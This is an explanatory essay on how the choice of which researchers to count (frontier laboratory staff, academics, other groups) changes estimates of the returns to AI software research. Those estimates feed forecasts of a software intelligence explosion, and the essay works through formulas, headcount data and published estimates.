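# Which researchers count as contributing to frontier algorithmic progress

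## Research effort, algorithmic efficiency and the question of whom to count

AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find better methods and data, so that the same computing power produces better systems. Economists and AI forecasters have tried to estimate how much research it takes to keep the methods improving, which matters for predicting what would happen if AI systems took over the research. They usually divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort.

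Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure, and measuring research effort adds the difficulty of deciding whose work to count. A few thousand people do research at the companies that train the most capable models. Perhaps hundreds of thousands do some kind of AI research, many of them at universities, at smaller companies or in open-source projects. An estimate that counts only the few thousand can differ greatly from one that counts everybody, even when both use the same efficiency figures.

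### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency, written A in this literature, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of computing power in training to reach a certain test score, and two years later researchers can reach the same score with 250 units. The computing power needed has fallen to a quarter, so A has quadrupled, which is two doublings.

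Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites a historical case. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so A doubled about every 16 months. Growth rates like this are often given in log points, which are changes in the natural logarithm. A doubling every year is 0.69 log points per year.

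For today's language models, the pace is faster and much less certain. The best guess in an essay from the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Error bars on the published estimates it collects range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. According to the same essay, "algorithmic" may be a misnomer, since much of the gain may have come from better training data.

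Efficiency can also refer to running a finished model rather than training it. This matters for automated research because a company can run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips if each copy needs less compute.

### The law of motion

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

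growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here I is research input, the measured amount of research effort credited with producing the gains. Its yearly values form an input series.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a fixed research staff can deliver. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall scale and depends on the units of the other quantities.

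Now suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β · g_A, while I^λ grows at the rate λ · g_I. Their product stays level only if the two rates cancel, so λ · g_I = β · g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. When research input doubles, efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. Some authors define r using the total research done to date instead of the current yearly effort. The two definitions agree under steady exponential growth, because the total and the yearly effort then grow at the same rate.

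The formula is attractive because it requires only two growth rates. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it for rough estimates. It can give misleading results when growth has been unsteady, particularly if λ is small.

### Why the threshold is one

Imagine that AI systems do all of the research and that the stock of chips, c, stays fixed. If software improvements halve the computing power that each automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research input is then no longer a matter of hiring. It equals c · A, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out, and putting c · A in place of I in the law of motion gives

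growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

How efficiency grows depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so r is above 1, each gain in efficiency makes the next gain come faster. This self-sustaining acceleration, with hardware fixed, is a software intelligence explosion, and in the model A reaches infinity in a finite time. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

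Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two such researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then a little over 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after eight months. In the long run the fizzling case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating case to about 1.7. Both cases have diminishing returns, since every doubling takes more papers than the one before, but progress fizzles only if the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers.

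Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that r must eventually drop below 1 as software nears physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are. The simple model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, whereas researchers need experiments to test their ideas. Epoch AI cautions that this model overstates the case for an explosion if the computing power needed for those experiments does not fall as software improves.

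Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a second requirement, that the share of research tasks AI can do at all must also grow fast enough, or the tasks left to humans will slow the rest of the research. Tadepalli's tests for efficiency and capability both have the growth of research input in the denominator, so counting different researchers would shift both together.

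Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and many are close to it. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize". The input series is among the unreliable data.

### Too narrow or too broad

Erdil and colleagues use computer chess to illustrate the problem. If A is the efficiency of chess engines, one could defend counting only the people who work on the leading engines, or counting everyone who works on game-playing programs, since ideas spread from one program to another. The choice makes a large difference in a young field, because the narrower group starts smaller and can grow much faster.

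The choice of whom to count can greatly change the estimate of r, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the leading chess engine teams grow from 10 people to 80 while the worldwide field grows from 1,000 to 2,000, and engines become four times as efficient over the same years. Efficiency has then doubled twice. The leading teams have doubled three times, so counting only them gives an r of about 0.67. Counting the whole field, which has doubled once, gives an r of 2, on the other side of the threshold.

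A series that misses exactly half of the relevant researchers every year still gives the right r, because θ absorbs the missing half. The estimate of r goes wrong when the number of people left out grows at a different rate from the number counted. Chan and colleagues make this point about estimates that use the number of people publishing papers in a domain as a proxy for research labour. Such a count leaves out neighbouring fields that also drive progress if the domain is drawn too narrowly, and includes people who do not contribute if it is drawn too broadly.

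A narrow count of AI researchers includes only staff at one or a few frontier laboratories, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability and computing power of their time. A broad count also includes researchers elsewhere.

Erdil and colleagues tried several input series to see which best explains the record of efficiency, with discouraging results. A serious input measure should at least explain the record better than the assumption that research effort has no effect (λ = 0), but often no candidate does. Progress and effort have both tended to rise smoothly, and smooth curves are easy to fit with almost any series that grows.

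Economists who study other technologies have had the same problem. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 work on whether ideas are getting harder to find supplies much of the method used for AI, considered the falling price of light as a case. They dropped it because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they "did not know how to construct a research series" that covered the relevant work.

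A headcount also weights every researcher equally. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection applies to both narrow and broad counts, but it is stronger against broad ones, which include people with more varied training and very unequal access to computing power.

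### The candidates and their numbers

Five groups could be counted: staff at frontier laboratories, researchers at other companies, academics, open-source developers, and researchers at Chinese laboratories. These groups overlap considerably, so adding up their separate totals would count some people two or three times. DeepSeek, for example, is a Chinese laboratory that also belongs with the open-source developers because it publishes its models' weights. It arguably became a frontier laboratory too when it nearly matched OpenAI's o1 model within months. University researchers also take part-time posts in industry, and company researchers publish papers, so a count of authors would include them.

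"Other companies" is an especially loosely defined group. If better data explains much of the recent gain in efficiency, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, firms that supply training data could also count as contributors. One of them, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, and few of the people who write and check its data would call themselves AI researchers.

Even the narrowest count is imprecise. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reported that OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. Those totals cover the whole company, and Epoch AI's analysis of job postings shows that sales and related work is the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. For Google, Epoch AI's *AI companies* database reports only the main AI division, which leaves out the kinds of support staff included in OpenAI's total. Sources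 also disagree about the totals. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* relays a caution from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, against the higher figures in circulation for that company. The set of frontier laboratories also changes, so a list of them can become wrong within a few years.

Chan and colleagues estimate that frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a middle figure of 50,000 AI researchers worldwide. The evidence for this figure is thin, since the modellers scaled it up from an earlier survey's count of about 20,000 different authors on machine-learning papers in 2019. At $100,000 each, 50,000 researchers cost $5 billion a year, and this spending can vary in the model by a factor of five either way. With salaries unchanged, that range corresponds to between 10,000 and 250,000 researchers.

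At the top of the range, Forethought suggests that "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of people do AI software research of some form, but adds that the vast majority of them are not working to advance the most capable systems. The highest figure is about a hundred times the lowest, but the two are based on different criteria for what a person has to do to count.

### Three tests for counting someone

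The loosest test is whether someone works on AI. It is easy to apply using job titles and author lists, and it produces the largest totals. But it also includes people whose work does not affect A for frontier models, such as a hospital team that adapts an existing image classifier to its own scans.

A stricter test is to count only people who produced something a frontier laboratory uses, such as a paper, code or a dataset. This excludes the hospital team but includes the academic whose training method ends up in a commercial model. Evidence is harder to find, since laboratories need not disclose what they use. Even when a laboratory adopts an outside method, the method may have added little to progress, because the laboratory's own staff may have been about to find it.

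The third test is whether progress would have come later without the person. Suppose that a university group publishes a method in March, and that a laboratory working privately on the same idea would have finished in May. The group would get credit for the method if judged by use, but under this test it gets credit only for the method arriving two months sooner. If nobody else had been close, the difference might have been years.

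Deciding whose effort counts in the law of motion requires something like the test of delay. I stands for the effort that makes A grow faster, so if removing a group would leave the path of A unchanged, that group's effort does not belong in I. The exponent λ allows for average duplication across everyone in the series, but it cannot correct for including the wrong people. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the university group, so estimates rely on payrolls and author lists, which mostly record who works on AI.

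Working at a frontier laboratory does not guarantee that a researcher contributes to frontier progress. Several companies pursue similar improvements at the same time, mostly without telling each other. A researcher who finds an improvement two months after a rival did has advanced the frontier no more than an academic who did the same, but a narrow count still includes that researcher in full.

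## How a wider or narrower count changes measured growth

A count can include outside researchers without treating them as equal to laboratory staff. Let L be the number of researchers at frontier laboratories and U the number everywhere else. The spillover weight, w, is the fraction at which an outside researcher's effort counts, relative to a laboratory researcher's. The name comes from "spillover", the economists' term for knowledge that one group produces and another group uses without fully paying for it. Research input is then

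I = L + w · U

Setting w to 0 gives the narrow count, and setting it to 1 counts everybody equally. At w = 0.1, ten outside researchers add as much to research input as one laboratory researcher.

To find the growth rate of I, suppose laboratory staff grow at the rate g_L and outsiders at the rate g_U. Over a short time, the laboratories add g_L · L researchers and the outside world adds g_U · U, which counts as w · g_U · U. Adding the two and dividing by I gives

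g_I = s · g_L + (1 − s) · g_U, where s = L / (L + w · U)

Here s is the laboratories' share of total input, so input growth is an average of the two groups' growth rates, weighted by their shares. The formula holds w constant. If w fell over time, input would grow more slowly than the formula gives.

### An illustrative example

The round numbers in this example are only illustrative. Frontier laboratories have 3,000 researchers, and their number grows by 0.85 log points a year. There are 100,000 outside researchers, and their number grows by 0.15 log points a year. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, so it roughly triples annually.

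With w = 0.01, the 100,000 outsiders count as 1,000 laboratory researchers. Total input is 4,000, of which the laboratories supply three quarters. Input growth is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.68, and dividing 1.1 by that gives an r of 1.6. The same steps for other weights give these results:

| Spillover weight w | Outsiders count as | Laboratories' share of input | Input growth (log points a year) | r |
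|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 75% | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 23% | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 3% | 0.17 | 6.5 |

A weight of 0.1 nearly triples r because outsiders greatly outnumber laboratory researchers. The effect of w depends on how it compares with L/U, the ratio of laboratory researchers to outsiders, which is 0.03 here. When w equals that ratio, the two groups supply equal shares of the input, and input growth falls to 0.50. At that weight, a year of an outsider's work counts as only about a week and a half of a laboratory researcher's. Anyone who wants to ignore outsiders in this example has to argue that their average contribution is well below that.

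As with the chess engines, the wider count raises r because effort doubles fewer times for the same progress. Efficiency here doubles about 1.6 times a year under either count. Laboratory staff double 1.2 times a year, while input at w = 0.1 doubles only 0.45 times.

A wider count raises r only if the number of outsiders grows more slowly than the number of laboratory staff. If it grew faster, a wider count would lower r. Because the formula takes an average, r in the example stays between 1.3, the value for laboratory staff alone, and 7.3, the value for outsiders alone, for any choice of w.

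### Adding computing power

Research uses computing power as well as people, and a similar average can combine them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure of total research effort from human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that help with the research. This measure grows at the average growth rate of the three inputs, each weighted by its share of spending.

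Spending shares can serve as weights if companies choose their inputs to get a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost. Such a company would shift money between chips and salaries until an extra dollar spent on either added the same amount of research effort. Each input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input alone rises by 1%.

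The laboratories' accounts can't be used to estimate w, the weight for outside researchers, because this method automatically sets it to zero. A laboratory pays nothing for a training technique it takes from a published university paper, so the technique's share of the budget is zero however useful it was.

Including chips makes the choice of w matter less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose that labour therefore gets a weight of one third, and that computing power gets the rest and grows 1.10 log points a year. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 in the earlier example then lowers total input growth from 1.02 to 0.84 and raises r from about 1.1 to 1.3, whereas r nearly tripled when people were the only input.

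But this calculation counts only the laboratories' chips. Universities and smaller companies run experiments too, and there is no obvious reason to leave out their hardware if their researchers are counted. Their computing power has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories', so including it would probably reduce input growth further and raise r again.

### How fast laboratory staff have grown

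Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year over 2023–2025, or 0.69 to 1.10 log points a year. They give the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic over 2022–2024, based on headcounts in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use the top of the range in their own calculation. If efficiency triples every year and staff is the only input, r is 1 at the top of the range and 1.6 at the bottom. The narrow count therefore leaves r quite uncertain, even without counting outside researchers.

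The range also depends on which laboratories are in the count. As of 2025, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly staff growth at a factor of 2.0 for OpenAI (0.69 log points), 2.4 for Anthropic (0.88) and 1.4 for DeepMind (0.34). It gives the three companies about 7,400, 2,300 and 6,700 employees. Weighting the growth rates by headcount, as in the formula above, gives combined growth of about 0.57 log points a year, below the range that Cunningham and colleagues report. Leaving out DeepMind raises the figure to 0.74.

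Sources also disagree about individual companies. According to the same essay, Epoch AI's figures show OpenAI growing by a factor of 1.7 a year (0.53 log points) and Anthropic by a factor of 3 (1.10). Some of the underlying estimates are dated only to a month or a year, and the choice of exact date can change a growth factor by as much as 0.4, so OpenAI's growth factor of 2.0 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4.

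Mixing sources distorts measured growth even more. The estimate of 7,400 OpenAI employees in 2025 relies heavily on market-research firms, while press reports in 2026 put the number at roughly 4,500. A series that switched from the first source to the second would show OpenAI losing almost 40% of its staff during a hiring boom.

Some recent staff figures are extrapolations. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee for OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff figures were older than its revenue figures, so it assumed that hiring had continued at the average pace of the previous six months. A growth rate calculated from such a figure therefore partly reflects the assumed pace of hiring.

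These are all counts of employees, but the law of motion takes the number of researchers as its input. Whitfill and Wu take their headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company, which does not separate research and engineering staff from product and operations staff. They assume that the ratio between the two groups stays constant, so total staff and research staff grow at the same rate. OpenAI and Anthropic's recent emphasis on sales hiring makes that assumption doubtful. Suppose a company doubles from 1,000 employees to 2,000 while the research share falls from 60% to 45%. Its research staff grow from 600 to 900, or 0.41 log points, while its total headcount grows by 0.69 log points.

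### How fast the outside groups have grown

The outside groups have grown more slowly, though the evidence on them is less direct. The most accessible figures for machine-learning authors are counts of their papers. Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 0.09 log points a year. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, or 0.28 log points a year. Either figure would overstate growth in the number of researchers if the average researcher now writes more papers. NeurIPS submissions also include work by laboratory staff.

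New doctorates roughly measure how quickly universities train researchers. At US universities, AI's share of new computer-science doctorates rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021. If the total number of computer-science doctorates had stayed level, new AI doctorates would have grown about 0.06 log points a year. Growth in the number of people entering the field each year can differ from growth in the number already working in it, and it is a poor guide to the number of professors because most people with doctorates do not get faculty jobs.

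China's research workforce has grown faster. Dongbi Data, a Chinese analytics firm, counted about 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015, and put the growth at 28.7% a year, or 0.25 log points. Some of them work at laboratories that arguably belong on the frontier list, and many others work at universities, so the figure cannot simply be added to U alongside a worldwide count of academics.

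| Group | Measure | Years | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | All staff | 2023–2025 | 0.69 to 1.10 |
| Machine-learning authors | AI publications | 2013–2023 | 0.09 |
| Machine-learning authors | NeurIPS submissions | 2023–2025 | 0.28 |
| New AI doctorates, US | Share of computer-science doctorates | 2010–2021 | 0.06 |
| AI researchers in China | Headcount | 2015–2024 | 0.25 |

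The illustrative rate of 0.15 for outsiders falls inside this range. With measured growth rates in place of the illustrative ones, and the same group sizes and efficiency growth, r lies between 1.0 and 1.6 when w = 0. When w = 0.1, r is about 4.8 if the laboratories grow at a rate of 0.69 and outsiders at 0.09, and about 2.3 if the rates are 1.10 and 0.28. Better data on growth rates could therefore change r by a factor of about two when w = 0.1, while the choice between w = 0 and w = 0.1 changes it by a factor of two to three.

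The formula extends to any number of groups. Each group's growth rate is weighted by its share of total input, so even a very fast-growing group has little effect on the total while it is small.

### Growth from a small base

Laboratories can show high growth rates partly because they have been small (the low-base effect). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 52 staff in 2016, so another 52 people would have doubled it. In 2023 The Information reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 since the start of the year, a rise of 1.26 log points from 215 hires. The same 215 people would have added only 0.002 log points to an outside group of 100,000.

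Proportional growth depends on the starting headcount as well as the number of people added. By The Information's count, OpenAI added about 400 people between February 2023 and later that year, which more than doubled its staff. Its reported plan for 2026 was to add about 3,500, nearly nine times as many, but that would increase its staff by only 0.58 log points, or about 79%.

A small base allows rapid growth but does not cause it. OpenAI's staff grew from 52 in 2016 to 375 in early 2023, an average of roughly 0.3 log points a year, and then grew much faster from that larger base. Funding seems to be the main explanation. The Information linked the 2023 hiring to the money AI companies had raised, which by then was $11 billion for OpenAI and more than $7 billion for Anthropic.

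The choice of years can therefore matter as much as the choice of people. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 by OpenAI's earlier staff growth of 0.3 gives an r of 3.7, while dividing it by OpenAI's staff growth of about 0.7 during 2023 gives 1.5. Ideally the two growth rates would cover the same period, but Cunningham and colleagues combine staff growth over 2022–2025 with an efficiency estimate that dates from 2024 and so cannot reflect gains made after that.

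Growth this fast cannot last. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extrapolates the Epoch AI figures, which it admits is reckless, and finds that Anthropic would have 360,000 employees in 2030 and 9.4 million in 2033, more than the whole US technology industry. At the essay's growth rates, Anthropic would employ 600 billion people by 2047. DeepMind, which is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, already grows at about half OpenAI's rate in log points.

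The choice of whom to count matters less as the laboratories grow, because they make up more of the total and their growth rate moves closer to everyone else's. Suppose that laboratory staff reach 20,000 and their growth slows to 0.34 log points a year, DeepMind's recent rate, while outsiders reach 150,000 and still grow by 0.15. With w = 0.1, total input grows by 0.26. The wider count then gives an r about 1.3 times as large as the narrow count does, compared with 2.7 times in the original example. This ratio doesn't depend on efficiency, since both versions of r use the same efficiency figure.

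The changing mix is also a problem for the naive method, which needs steady growth. If laboratory staff grow at a constant 0.85 and outsiders at a constant 0.15, their sum does not grow steadily. With w = 0.1, its growth rate starts at 0.31 and rises to 0.41 after one year and 0.65 after three, as the laboratories' share of the input increases. With efficiency growth fixed at 1.1, measured r falls from 3.5 to 1.7 over those three years, even if the difficulty of research does not change. A wide count therefore needs a full yearly series.

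### When researchers move between groups

Frontier laboratories recruit from universities and other companies. In a series that includes only frontier laboratory staff, each recruit appears as a new researcher, even if that person had been doing useful AI research for years.

If a laboratory with 3,000 researchers hires 600 from universities in a year, the laboratory-only series rises by 20%, or 0.18 log points. The whole increase is real only if the recruits' university work had no effect on frontier models. If they were already contributing as much as laboratory staff, total input has not changed. When a university researcher counts as a fraction w of a laboratory researcher, each move adds 1 to the laboratory-only series but 1 − w to total input. With w = 0.1, the real increase is equivalent to 540 laboratory researchers.

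The people who move are probably not average outsiders, though. Laboratories try to hire researchers whose work has already proved useful, so recruits should have a higher weight than academics in general. If that weight were 0.5, only 300 of the 600 would represent additional effort. A count that applies one average weight to everyone outside would still overstate the gain from hiring them. On the other hand, recruits may become much more productive once they have a laboratory's computing power, which would be a real gain.

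When researchers move between laboratories, they create the same problem for a count that follows one company over time. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They appear as new frontier researchers in a count of Anthropic's staff alone, but not in a count that pools the two companies.

Reorganisations can also distort measured growth. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI uses that division's staff as its figure for Google after the merger. A series that counted only DeepMind before the merger and the combined division afterwards would show a burst of hiring, when existing Google employees had only changed divisions. Including Google Brain from the beginning avoids this.

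Companies that enter a dataset partway through can also produce false growth. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts begin in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Adding them up by year would make measured research input jump in 2022 and again in 2023. Whitfill and Wu avoid this because they compare each company with itself over time to test whether computing power can substitute for researchers. Someone building an input series could instead calculate each year's growth using only the companies present in both that year and the previous one. This removes the jumps but misses any researchers a newly founded company brought into the field in its first year.

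Counts based on publications have the opposite problem, because a professor who joins a company that publishes little disappears from the author lists. The outside group appears to shrink by one even if the professor's research continues with far more computing power. The same move raises measured growth inside the laboratories and lowers it outside, which exaggerates the difference between the two groups' growth in research effort.

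## Whom the published estimates have counted

The main published estimates of r count the members of one group equally and leave out everyone else, rather than using spillover weights. The earlier estimates count authors or papers in a scholarly database, while the later ones mostly count employees of frontier laboratories. An author count can be broader than a staff count because it includes people at any employer. It can also be narrower, because it includes only people who publish on the right subject, whereas a staff count includes employees doing any kind of work.

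### Authors in four fields

Erdil and colleagues identified researchers using OpenAlex, a database that labels scholarly works with the concepts they cover. Their input series for image recognition is the number of different people who published work labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". They used a single label for each of three other fields: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (finding the best option under linear constraints).

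The growth rates of these series can be worked out from the results. In image recognition, efficiency doubled every nine months, which is 0.92 log points a year, and the naive method gave an r of 1.45. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the number of authors grew by about 0.64 log points a year, so it nearly doubled annually. The same calculation gives 0.46 for reinforcement learning, 0.08 for SAT solvers and 0.07 for linear programming.

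The main estimates come from a more careful statistical method, which gives a median r of 1.44 for image recognition, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming. SAT solvers have the highest r even though their efficiency grew less than half as fast as that of image recognition, because their number of authors grew only about an eighth as fast.

The image-recognition series includes researchers from many kinds of employers but covers a narrow range of subjects. Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, so one who switched to it in 2014 would be counted as new, just as hiring a professor adds to a laboratory's headcount. Someone who improved a general training method without mentioning images would probably not appear, and neither would a company engineer who published nothing.

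An estimate of r can depend as much on which research subjects are counted as on which employers are. Stanford's count of all AI publications grew by only 0.09 log points a year over nearly the same decade. Dividing the growth in image recognition efficiency by that figure would give an r above 10. Hardly anyone would defend such a broad count, since much AI research has nothing to do with recognising images, but the right boundary could well lie between the two.

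Erdil and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4 for image recognition, but they assume that the author count is the right input, so the interval does not include uncertainty about whom to count. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to this choice and that they have too little data to make it in a more principled way. For each of these fields they had only one average rate of efficiency growth, so they could not tell whether efficiency changed more closely in line with the size of one group than another.

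### Estimates built on the vision authors

In Forethought's first report, Eth and Davidson adopt all four of these results and give the most weight to image recognition because that field is closest to today's AI. They warn that the true uncertainty is wider than the interval, because the number of authors may not match the real research input and the average quality of researchers may have changed. If many of the new authors were beginners, effective research input grew more slowly than the number of authors, and r was higher than 1.4.

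The report also covers a much broader case, algorithms of all kinds, where the median one became about 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. To estimate research input, Eth and Davidson looked at the growth of computing as an occupation in the United States. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs increased about 12-fold, master's degrees in computer science 20-fold and bachelor's degrees 25-fold. They take this as roughly 7% growth a year, which gives an r of about 4.

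The number of jobs grew by 0.056 log points a year and the number of bachelor's degrees by 0.073, so r is 4.4 using jobs or 3.4 using degrees. Most programmers build software and never try to invent a faster algorithm. The series also leaves out the rest of the world. Forethought recommends taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

Eth and Davidson's overall best guess is an r of 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. They do not adjust the author counts for the many researchers who do not work on the most capable systems. Doing so could raise or lower their estimate of r, depending on how fast the number of relevant authors grew.

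Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and adjusts it step by step:

- Better training also makes models more capable, which doubles r to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise it to about 4.
- A fixed supply of computing power for experiments lowers it to about 3.
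- Researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers on which to find new methods, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Returns will probably worsen before AI can automate research fully, which leaves 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden give the final figure a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r exceeds 1. None of the five adjustments concerns which researchers to count, so their estimate for frontier language models in the late 2020s still depends on how many people published deep-learning papers about images between 2012 and 2022.

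Each adjustment multiplies r by a factor, so an error in the original count carries through to the final estimate. If the effort behind image recognition had grown by 0.85 log points a year, as OpenAI's staff later did, instead of 0.64, the starting estimate would be 1.1 and the final one about 0.93. If the range around the final estimate stayed as wide, the chance that r exceeds 1 would drop to 47%. If the relevant effort had grown half as fast as the number of authors, the final estimate would be 2.4.

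### Language-model papers and OpenAI's own resources

Ho and Whitfill show most clearly how much the choice matters, because they estimate r for language models with two different input series. The first is the yearly number of papers in OpenAlex labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They count papers instead of authors to give more weight to productive researchers, who publish more. Tadepalli, who compares published estimates, lists the resulting r as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

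Counting papers instead of authors makes some difference by itself. For image recognition, Ho and Whitfill use the same two labels as Erdil and colleagues and get an r of 1.26, compared with 1.44 from the author count. Counting papers would give a lower r if the number of papers grew faster than the number of people writing them, though the two analyses may also differ in other ways.

Ho and Whitfill criticize their own paper count. Residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, are common in language models, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. The idea drew heavily on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the people behind it. Counting all vision papers, however, would add much work that never helped language models. The count also omits the many people who train models without writing papers about it.

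Their second series covers the people and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, and annual spending on computing power by 1.3. Ho and Whitfill weight the two by their shares of research spending, two thirds for computing power and one third for people. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points a year, this gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

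The two series put r on opposite sides of the threshold, but they differ in two ways. The OpenAI series covers one company instead of the field, and it includes computing power as well as staff. Counting OpenAI's staff alone gives 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. Going from papers to OpenAI's staff lowers r from 1.9 to 1.3, and adding computing power lowers it to 0.96. In proportional terms, the change from papers to staff accounts for a little over half of the gap.

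Besides changing whom to count, that first step replaces papers with employees, a longer period with the years since ChatGPT's release, and a statistical fit with simple division. An r of 1.9 implies that papers grew by very roughly 0.6 log points a year, which is below OpenAI's 0.85 but far above the 0.09 for AI publications as a whole. The paper count covers a broad range of employers in a young, fast-growing subject, and the difference from OpenAI would probably have been larger in an older subject.

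The spending shares affect r much less. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing power, which makes the computing share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, raises the computing share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint. The r is 0.99 with the 59% share and 0.93 with the 75% share.

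Disagreement about OpenAI's headcount also has a limited effect once computing power is included. Using the lowest growth rate reported for its staff, 0.53 log points a year, would raise r from 1.3 to 2.1 if only staff are counted, but only from 0.96 to 1.05 if computing power is counted too. A more serious problem is that the computing series measures spending in dollars. If computing power became cheaper over these years, the amount OpenAI could use grew faster than its spending, and r would be lower than 0.96.

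### What adding academia would do

Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher than their estimates, because OpenAI's researchers often draw on academic work that the second series leaves out. Academia's staff and computing power have probably both grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Companies own a rising share of the large clusters of AI chips, and universities produce a falling share of notable models. Ho and Whitfill did not calculate how much adding academia would raise r, because nobody has good figures for academics' past use of computing power.

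By a rough calculation, a small amount of outside research would be enough to raise r to the threshold of 1. Suppose total academic effort, counting both people and computing power, grew by 0.3 log points a year. If academics supplied 6% of the effective research input behind OpenAI's progress, average input growth would fall from 1.15 to 1.10, and r would rise from 0.96 to 1. If they supplied a quarter, r would be about 1.2.

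In a footnote, Ho and Whitfill suggest that the academic share might be tiny because ideas from outside the major AI companies may be much less useful. It is often unclear whether these ideas will work with the computing power used for frontier models. If a university group showed that a method helps a small model, an AI company would still have to test whether the benefit holds at a thousand times the scale. If most such ideas fail that test, the average outside researcher should get a weight close to zero, though the few whose ideas do scale might warrant a high one.

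The choice matters even more under another assumption that Ho and Whitfill consider. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers grows but the computing power for experiments does not. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, only a third of the usual feedback remains, and r must exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. All their published estimates are below 3. If efficiency grows by 1.1 log points a year, r exceeds 3 only when research input grows by less than 0.37 log points a year, well under any of the growth rates they use. Input growth could be that low if outside researchers dominate the count.

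### Laboratory staff in the 2026 estimates

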